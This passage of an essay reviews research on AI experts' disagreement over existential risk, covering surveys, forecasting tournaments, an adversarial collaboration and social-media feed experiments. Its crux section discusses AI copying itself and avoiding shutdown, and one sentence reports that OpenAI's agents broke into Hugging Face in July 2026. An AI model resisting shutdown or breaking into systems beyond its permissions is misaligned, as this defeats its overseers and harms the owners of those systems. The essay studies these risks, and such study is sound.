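Both large surveys are old by the standards of the field. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), an early report on the UCL results, warned that the fieldwork predated reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Grace wrote in October 2025 that results from a 2024 round of her survey were coming soon. The 2026 survey that Sandle covered found a majority for a slowdown or a halt, which suggests that concern has since grown, but it can't establish this because it asked a different group of people a question about policy.

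Smaller surveys show that answers depend heavily on what the question is about. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher who agrees might still expect existential danger from some later method, but not soon.

Employers seem to matter for some views and not for others. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* found that university experts were much more likely than industry experts to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly. The UCL team found that company researchers were more inclined to think the public worries too much about AI. Yet the share naming existential risk as their main worry was about the same in universities and companies, according to Karanam.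 This is surprising if people absorb their fears of extinction from talk at work, but so few people named existential risk that the UCL survey could easily miss a moderate difference.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer panel, LEAP, which repeatedly asks the same experts about AI. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, records an error in how the institute reported an early result. The institute had said that panel members gave a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 an average probability of 23 percent. Critics noticed that members had instead estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled that scenario. Someone who expects 23 percent of colleagues to say so may be quite sure that those colleagues will be wrong. The institute corrected the wording in November 2025. Because LEAP follows the same people,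 it could also show whether changes in reading come before changes in worry if its organisers asked members what they read.

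## Experiments and tournaments that exposed experts to opposing arguments

Experimenters can go beyond surveys by choosing what people read, or having people who disagree work together, and then asking for the same estimates again. A few teams have done this with AI experts, over periods ranging from five minutes to four months. Most of the experts kept their original views, and researchers disagree about what to conclude from that.

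### A passage, a list of preferred texts and a talk

Field built a small experiment into his survey of 111 experts. Each person read one of four randomly assigned passages, each taking less than five minutes to read. One was an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, on the difficulty of keeping AI systems' goals in line with people's. Another was from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning mainly about technologies other than AI, and a third was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The fourth, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison. Everyone rated the same nine statements about advanced AI before and after reading.

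Eighty-seven people continued past the passage. Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance, and readers of the alarming passages responded much like readers of the WIRED article. Field suggests that people hold coherent worldviews and may be defensive about them.

An experiment this small can't support much of a conclusion. With about 22 readers per passage, a comparison of two passages has a four in five chance of detecting a gap of 0.85 standard deviations, or about one point on the five-point scale, and would often miss smaller gaps. Comparing how much each person's answers changed is more sensitive because it accounts for differences in their initial views. If answers before and after reading correlate at 0.8, the detectable gap falls to about 0.6 points, which is still a large effect to expect from five minutes of reading. To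 detect a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations between final answers, Field would have needed about 400 readers per passage.

His result makes it unlikely that one short passage converts experts. The passage could still have a small effect, and someone who reads a similar one every day for years may experience that effect many times.

Field's nine statements were based on interviews that Vael Gates conducted in 2022 with around 100 AI researchers. Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked the researchers for their reactions. In a follow-up, Gates and Collin Burns studied which AI safety texts such researchers found compelling. According to Field, they preferred texts written for a machine-learning audience, usually by machine-learning researchers, with more technical detail and less philosophy. Some results of Field's own test fit this preference. Readers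 rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible, one objected to naive extrapolation from a graph, and another complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

A person can recognise the best case for a view and still reject it, so preferring certain texts is not the same as changing one's mind. But these preferences matter when judging whether a sceptic has "read the arguments". A machine-learning researcher who gave up on a philosophical essay after ten pages has read the case for existential risk in the form least likely to persuade them.

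People new to the subject seem easier to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies develop it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

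That pattern would make sense if an argument changes people's minds most the first time they hear it. However, the study had no comparison group, one of its authors gave the talk, and people who have just listened to a warning about extinction may feel some pressure to agree with it. Kestin and Soares also asked only after the event how much people had known beforehand. People whose views had changed a lot might then have decided that they hadn't known much, which would by itself link low knowledge to large changes. The audience was also far from typical, with a median estimate of around 50 percent before the talk, compared with 5 percent among the researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

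### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gave experts much longer to argue. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or another threat, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Hadshar, who helped write up the results, describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

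*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four months of discussion, neither AI specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 and 2.13 percent. Specialists also gave higher risks than superforecasters for the other threats, but the gap was widest for AI.

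Several readers thought the tournament's participants had not really engaged with one another, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote some of these complaints in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never come across the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Another commentator had seen team discussions tail off as the tournament went on.

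Peter McCluskey, who took part in the tournament, noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent AI advances were hype, and he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed. This is an epistemic bubble in Nguyen's sense. It also weakened the tournament as a test, because someone who can't explain their view to an outsider is unlikely to persuade one.

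### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute designed its next study with these complaints in mind. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree conduct a study together under rules both sides accept. It took place in April and May 2023, and the team published an article about it in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The 11 sceptical participants, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. This meant extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years in which either the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion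 a year. The organisers began their search for concerned participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

The sceptics had more exposure to the other side's case than the concerned group. The organisers asked them to read *The Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why AI may make this century decisive, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question sessions with AI risk experts, some from Google DeepMind. Everyone debated on a private forum and had a call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

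| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned (11 people) | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical (11 people) | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but the concerned median was still 167 times the sceptical one, down from 250 times. The two groups never overlapped, and the most worried sceptic finished at 2 percent while the least worried concerned participant finished at 2.4.

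Little of even this modest movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release that spring, and one of these three halved a forecast of 60 percent. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, which could have come from the discussions. One moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and one gave no reason. Not counting one who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

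### Is a lack of exposure to blame?

Rosenberg and colleagues treat their results as moderate evidence that the groups' disagreement did not come from failing to engage with each other. Ezra Karger, one of the study's leaders, went further in the 80,000 Hours interview *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said he thought the researchers could reject that explanation, though he invited readers to judge for themselves.

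Their main evidence is a survey at the end of the project, in which everyone listed the best arguments on both sides. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. Concerned participants gave much the same list when they described the sceptics' case. The sceptics, in turn, correctly reported that the concerned group thought alignment was technically hard, progress was fast and competition made companies careless. Concerned participants also reversed the sceptics' first argument, saying that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

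Rosenberg and colleagues judged for themselves how well the lists matched. A stricter test would have asked outsiders to guess which side had written each list. Some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them or got facts wrong, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. One sceptic wrote that the concerned participants spent "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". Being able to list an opponent's arguments doesn't show that a person trusts the opponent enough to give those arguments weight.

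Others objected to how the organisers chose participants. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's newsletter, argued that if one picks the most sceptical superforecasters and the most worried safety experts, it is unsurprising that their views don't change. This is a fair objection to applying the result to AI researchers in general, most of whom are somewhere in between and may be easier to persuade. But the study is evidence against the simplest version of the reading explanation, that sceptics doubt the risk only because they haven't met the arguments. If that were true, 80 hours with those arguments should have substantially changed the views of at least one or two of the 11 sceptics.

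The project was a weaker test of whether skeptical arguments would move the concerned group, because that group had less to read and spent less than half as much time as the skeptics. It also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much these 22 people's views would have changed in those eight weeks without the project.

When the interviewer asked whether more time would have helped, Karger said that participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and that there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. There is also no evidence that it wouldn't have. A researcher who has worked in one community for ten years has spent many thousands of hours on its reading and conversation. Eight weeks of opposing arguments can show that missing arguments weren't enough to explain the disagreement, but not that those ten years had no effect on which arguments the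 researcher finds plausible.

Scholars in other fields don't often convert each other this way either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent reported a change in beliefs, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent said it was complicated. The paper adds that scholars rarely abandoned their original theory but often came away with a more nuanced view of the problem.

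### How to score a crux

The organisers also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger question. They wanted cruxes that events would settle by 2030, so that people could learn something before 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four.

For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers calculated each participant's forecast for the case in which the event didn't happen. They then scored the question by how much, on average, its answer would reduce the participant's uncertainty.

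Suppose Alice puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks some event has a 50 percent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will raise her forecast to 30 percent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 10 percent. Her average future forecast must still be 20 percent, because if she expected it to end up higher, she should already have raised it.

The usual measure of uncertainty for a forecast *p* is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is zero at certainty and highest at 50 percent. At Alice's current forecast of 20 percent, it is 0.500. One answer to the question would move her to 30 percent and raise her uncertainty to 0.611, and the other would move her to 10 percent and lower it to 0.325. Those two values average 0.468, so on average the question removes 0.032, or about 6.5 percent of the uncertainty that learning the outcome would remove.

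This would have been a very good crux by the study's standards. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example that scores about 2 percent, similar to the questions that ranked highest for the concerned group. In it, someone who puts the risk at 20 percent gives a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would move to 28 percent if it did and 15.7 percent if it didn't. The median score for each person's own best question was 5.3 percent in the concerned group and 9.5 percent among the sceptics.

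The organisers scored separately how much each question would narrow the gap between two people, because a question can be informative to both without bringing them closer. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

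The figure is so low because the sceptics gave the finding only a 1 percent chance, though it would have raised their forecast tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent. Someone at 0.1 percent also can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance of later moving to 1 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if one question were likely to settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

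Several favourite topics of debate were nearly useless as cruxes. Faster American economic growth, AI-written apps and academic articles, and government testing requirements would not have changed the median participant's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe in either group. AI solving new mathematical problems would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate either. The sceptics gave this a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure. It mattered slightly to the concerned group, whose median forecast of catastrophe was 20 percent if it happened and about 24 percent if it didn't. Pointing to AI's mathematical results is therefore unlikely to alarm sceptics like these.

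Both groups cared about what their own peers came to think. The median concerned participant expected to drop to 6 percent if respected alignment researchers changed their minds by 2030, and the median sceptic expected to rise to 1 percent if superforecasters as a group did. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably saw such a shift as a sign that important new information had come out, though they acknowledge that people may simply defer to their peers. Either way, a person's choice of peers matters a great deal. This is some of the best evidence that social circles affect beliefs about AI risk even among people who know the opposing arguments, although participants might not change their views as they expected to.

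These scores depend on conditional forecasts, which are hard to make and check. Participants could have read the question as asking how much an event would itself change the risk, or what else would probably be true in a world where it had happened. Most seem to have chosen the second reading. Under that reading, a new safety law might have raised someone's forecast of the risk, because only alarming events would have led a government to pass it. Skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to conditional questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute found in about 2025 that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions.

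### What they still disagreed about

The groups' forecasts were closer on some other questions than in their headline figures. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 88 percent. The organisers then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the death of half of humanity and a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group put the chance of such an outcome at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent.

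Much of the disagreement was therefore about time. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450. Widening the definition of disaster can't explain most of the agreement at a thousand years, because when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity before 2100, the medians were still 32 percent for the concerned group and 1 percent for the sceptics.

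The definition still matters to some people. One reader of the institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on extinction confusing. That reader otherwise viewed AI much as the concerned group did, but would have looked much more like a sceptic on the study's main question.

The groups also started from different assumptions about how the world works. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so the burden of proof was on anyone predicting the rapid end of humanity. Concerned participants started from the idea that a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. Sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting, but would have changed their views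 in response to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field cites, describes a similar divide within AI research between an engineering approach, which reasons from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments about the limits of very advanced systems. Either habit could come from years of reading, from training or from temperament, and an eight-week project can't separate these causes. In the earlier tournament, people who expected one kind of catastrophe also tended to expect others, so the difference isn't specific to AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was closer to a demonstration than to a theory. Asking the same 22 people for new forecasts would show whether the sceptics change theirs as they said they would.

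### Whose forecasts held up

The 2022 tournament also included questions about the near future, and 38 of its 172 questions now have known answers. Four of these were about AI: three on scores on standard tests of language models, and one on when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI did so in July 2025. The figures below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, show the probability each group gave to what happened.

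| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it more. The specialists gave the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, these likelihood ratios favour the specialists' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1 if the four questions are treated as independent, and by closer to 3 to 1 if they are treated as a single surprise. The questions are far from independent, because AI improving faster than expected lies behind all four outcomes.

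Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. On the Olympiad medal question, the superforecasters' 2.3 percent scores 0.95 and the specialists' 8.6 percent scores 0.84, both much worse than a 50 percent forecast. Judging them on this question alone would be harsh, because anyone who makes many careful forecasts will sometimes see a 2 percent event happen. A fair judgement needs a whole set of questions, including those where nothing surprising occurred.

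Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) describes a version of the score that the institute introduced in March 2026 for its tests of AI forecasters. Always giving 50 percent odds earns a score of 50 percent, and perfect foresight earns 100. This version ranks forecasters in the same order as the original score.

Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, specialists more so. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists in both AI and climate expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but only the AI specialists were closer to the truth. Their better forecasts may therefore reflect general optimism about technology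 as well as knowledge of AI. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, LEAP, has since followed a larger group. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and 20 percent by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. A proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was made with AI in November 2026, little more than a year after the survey.

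Panel members underestimated the pace of AI progress again in spring 2026. The institute asked them to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by December. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results at 3.1 hours, so more than four fifths of the rise expected over eight months had appeared in less than three weeks.

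The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares panel members' answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Experts' average expectation for AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months without an organised debate, which suggests that forecasters change their minds more readily in response to events than to opponents' arguments. The scale measures importance, not harm, so someone who thinks AI will matter as much as agriculture may still expect it to do mostly good. In the same survey, 70 percent of superforecasters and 58 percent of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

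Forecasters also misjudged AI's progress at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the institute's analysis suggested by July 2026 that AI had matched superforecasters on its set of questions, and an AI won a seasonal forecasting cup that September. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found ten professional forecasters ahead of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin that chance could easily explain. Cowen's forecast was right, at least for ordinary questions with answers a few months away.

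Some of the people most worried about AI have erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI, predicted faster progress than has occurred. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a review by the same authors, put the actual pace at about 70 to 90 percent of the predicted one. That is a much smaller error than giving a 2.3 percent chance to something that happened three years later, but the authors were assessing their own work, and a pace is easier to get roughly right than a date.

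### Why a good record says little about extinction

The tournament's results do not support settling the argument over extinction by trusting whoever has forecast best so far. When the institute sorted participants by their accuracy on the 38 questions, the more accurate ones held much the same range of views about long-term risks as the less accurate ones. The correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero.

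One reason is that the Brier score barely penalizes errors about rare events. If a disaster happens 1 percent of the time, a forecaster who always says 0.1 percent is wrong by a factor of ten, but on average scores only 0.00008 worse than one who always says 1 percent. For events that happen half the time, a forecaster who says 60 percent scores 0.01 worse than one who says 50 percent, a penalty more than a hundred times as large. A person can therefore have an excellent record on ordinary questions while being badly wrong about small probabilities, and the sceptics and everyone else disagree largely about small probabilities.

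The benchmark and extinction questions also differ in kind. Most research on forecasting skill covers events up to two years ahead, whereas the extinction question runs to 2100. Benchmark scores measure how capable AI has become, and the two groups in the adversarial collaboration already agreed that it would become extremely capable this century. They disagreed about whether such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond, and a mathematics benchmark doesn't help settle any of these questions. Still, a better record of forecasting AI progress deserves some weight with anyone whose low p(doom) depends on AI improving slowly.

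Survival to 2100 is only 1.25 times as likely on the sceptics' final forecast as on the concerned group's. Even that outcome would therefore be only slightly stronger evidence between the two groups than ten years of survival would be between Hubinger and LeCun.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly think the field as a whole has too few settled forecasts to show whose probabilities deserve trust. Language models drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and people checked it. They also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. If that is right, shared sources aren't enough to produce agreement, though colleagues who look at the same data at work may read very different things at home.

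## Experiments on social feeds, hostile critics and satire

Few AI researchers will spend 80 hours in an organised debate with the other side. Most encounter opposing views in social media feeds, hostile posts or jokes. Experimenters have tested all three, but on the general public and mostly on American politics. The results carry over only in part, because AI researchers know far more about AI than a typical voter knows about tax policy, and their views on AI risk are usually newer than a voter's party loyalty.

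### Changing the feed for three months

The largest experiments ran on Facebook and Instagram from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the American presidential election. University researchers designed them with staff at Meta, which owns both platforms. Meta could not block the results, but the project's outside observer, Michael Wagner, thought the company had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, as Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Wagner also called the studies rigorous.

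Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested an obvious remedy for information bubbles, showing people less from their own side. Facebook's software estimated the political leaning of every user, page and group. For about half of the 23,377 participants, it then ranked posts from like-minded sources lower in the feed. These people saw 92 such posts a day instead of 143, and the share of their feed from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 36.2 percent.

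Their attitudes did not measurably change. The team had chosen eight measures in advance, including dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. It could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on every measure.

What people read changed less than those figures suggest, though. Much of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning, and posts from sources on the other side rose only from about 55 a day to about 71. Politics made up 6.9 percent of what the median Facebook user saw, and 13.5 percent for the average participant in a companion experiment, so the treatment probably added only one or two political posts a day from the other side. A "like-minded source" could also be a relative who shared the user's politics but posted about other things.

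An AI researcher who uses X for work may see little except posts about AI. Cutting a third of the posts from their own camp would remove far more relevant material than the Facebook experiment did, so its null result is weak evidence about researchers. Its findings on engagement may apply to researchers better. Participants were more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to do so with posts from the other side. A researcher who adds opposing accounts to a feed may likewise scroll past them.

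Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. The study had around 40,000 volunteers, according to Inquirer Technology's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*. Again, neither the participants' views on issues nor their feelings about the other party changed significantly, although the content of their feeds did. On Facebook, uncivil content fell by 43 percent, but political content rose by 15 percent and content from untrustworthy sources by 69 percent, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

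Two summaries of this experiment misstated how much less time people spent on the platform with a chronological feed. The group with the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time on the platform than the average American user, and the chronological group spent 37 percent more. The chronological group therefore spent about 21 percent less time than the ranked group (1.37 divided by 1.73 is 0.79). Inquirer Technology reported that it spent about half as much, and Iyer's primer, which is meant to help people assess the research, gives the reduction as 73 percent.

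In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later pointed out a more serious problem. Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to hold back false claims of voter fraud. These changes, which Guess and colleagues had not reported, altered the ordinary feed used as the comparison.

In the original experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other Meta data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent over the same period. If the emergency changes caused that whole fall and did not affect chronological feeds, the usual gap between the two feeds would be nearer 22 percent. This correction applies to what people saw, and nobody knows whether it would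 change the result for attitudes. But Nyhan and colleagues ran their experiment in the same months, so their comparison group was also using a version of Facebook that showed less untrustworthy news than usual.

### Switching an algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the platform's help. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a chronological tab and an algorithmic one. The team paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned tab for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. About three quarters of them had been using the algorithmic tab beforehand.

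Among the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm shifted in a conservative direction on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations overall. With a gap that size, a random person who switched would be more conservative than a random person who did not about 53 percent of the time. The gap was clearer on one question, where 40.9 percent of those who switched expressed a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4 percent of those who did not. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had already been using it.

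Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. In the chronological feed these users would now see, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore still sees posts from many of the accounts they found through it.

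The raw figures fit this account. Among people who had been on the algorithm all along, 41.0 percent held a negative view of Zelensky, almost exactly the rate that newcomers reached within seven weeks. However, the two groups differed in age, race and education. The team adjusted for these differences, but people who deliberately choose a chronological feed may still react differently to what they read. The effect also appeared almost entirely among Republicans and independents, which suggests that the feed mostly changed the views of people who were already receptive.

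This limits how well a chronological feed can remedy an AI researcher's filter bubble. A researcher who followed a dozen accounts that X suggested in the week of Coxon's resignation would still see posts from all twelve after switching to the chronological feed. The experiment measured only politics, so it can't show which AI camp X favours. But posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one, and 11 percent came from news organisations, against 27 percent. An AI post that excites or angers people has a better chance of reaching a researcher than a sober report on the same event.

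### Why a few weeks can miss the effect of years

All the Facebook participants had used the platform before the experiment, many of them for years. If it had already shaped their views, a three-month change would test only whether those views quickly reverse. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture cumulative effects. But people who had joined Facebook long ago responded no differently from recent arrivals, which is a small reason to doubt that such effects are large.

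Slow effects are also too small to detect in a short study. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro estimate that Americans' preference for their own party over the other grew by about 1.1 standard deviations in roughly 40 years, or about 0.007 every three months. Nyhan and colleagues could not detect effects on this kind of hostility smaller than 0.019. Even if social media had caused the whole rise and their experiment had stopped it completely, the effect would have been too small for them to detect. There is also evidence against social media having caused most of the rise, since hostility grew fastest among older people when they were the least likely to be online.

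The same arithmetic applies to AI risk. A researcher might start with a p(doom) of 5 percent and read a forum where each month's posts raise the odds by 2 percent. After two months the figure would be 5.2 percent, and no survey would pick up the change because people answer in round numbers. After ten years it would be 36 percent. We don't know whether reading works this way. Its effect could level off once the reader has met the main arguments, or fade between visits, but a two-month experiment would produce much the same result in every case.

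Experimenters also change only one person's feed at a time. A participant's friends kept their ranked feeds, and what they shared still reached the participant. A laboratory where everyone reads the same newsletter is different, because the newsletter also influences people through conversations with colleagues. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they note that increasing it might have a larger effect. The results of the X experiment are consistent with this.

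The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift within weeks, while political identities take much longer to change. By analogy, a researcher's opinion of a new safety bill might closely follow their feed, while their membership of the AI safety or AI ethics community would hardly change.

### Hostile posts

A feed can also change how people feel about their opponents. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which identified political posts expressing at least four of eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, opposition to cooperating with it or support for political violence. After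 three days with the ordinary feed, the extension spent a week moving these posts down for some participants and adding more of them for others.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 than their comparison group did. People who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The true effects could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to more than 4 degrees. The paper's earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), equates the estimated effects to about three years of the national trend in affective polarization. Anger and sadness also rose and fell with the number of hostile posts while people were scrolling, but the differences were no longer significant in a survey after the week ended.

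A small number of posts produced the colder feelings. The extension added about 11 posts a day on average, and 5 or fewer for half of the people in that group, all from their own side. Three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

This seems to conflict with the Facebook experiments, where three months of changes did not affect hostility between the parties. The results may differ because Nyhan and colleagues changed who the posts came from, and most of those posts were not political, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted only hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues also asked about feelings the day after the experiment ended, during an election campaign, and did not check whether the effect lasted.

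If the result carries over, a researcher who sees several posts a day mocking "doomers", or mocking people who want AI to advance faster, would come to like those people less without necessarily changing p(doom). That could still affect beliefs later, because Nguyen's account of echo chambers depends on distrust, and people who dislike a camp have a reason to discount its next experiment. Nobody has run the experiment on scientists, who may be more forgiving of colleagues than voters are of the other party, or less forgiving because they compete with them for jobs and grants.

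### Paying people to hear the other side

A well-known experiment by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), casts doubt on the advice to follow one's opponents. They surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter (now X) at least three times a week, then paid a random selection to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side.

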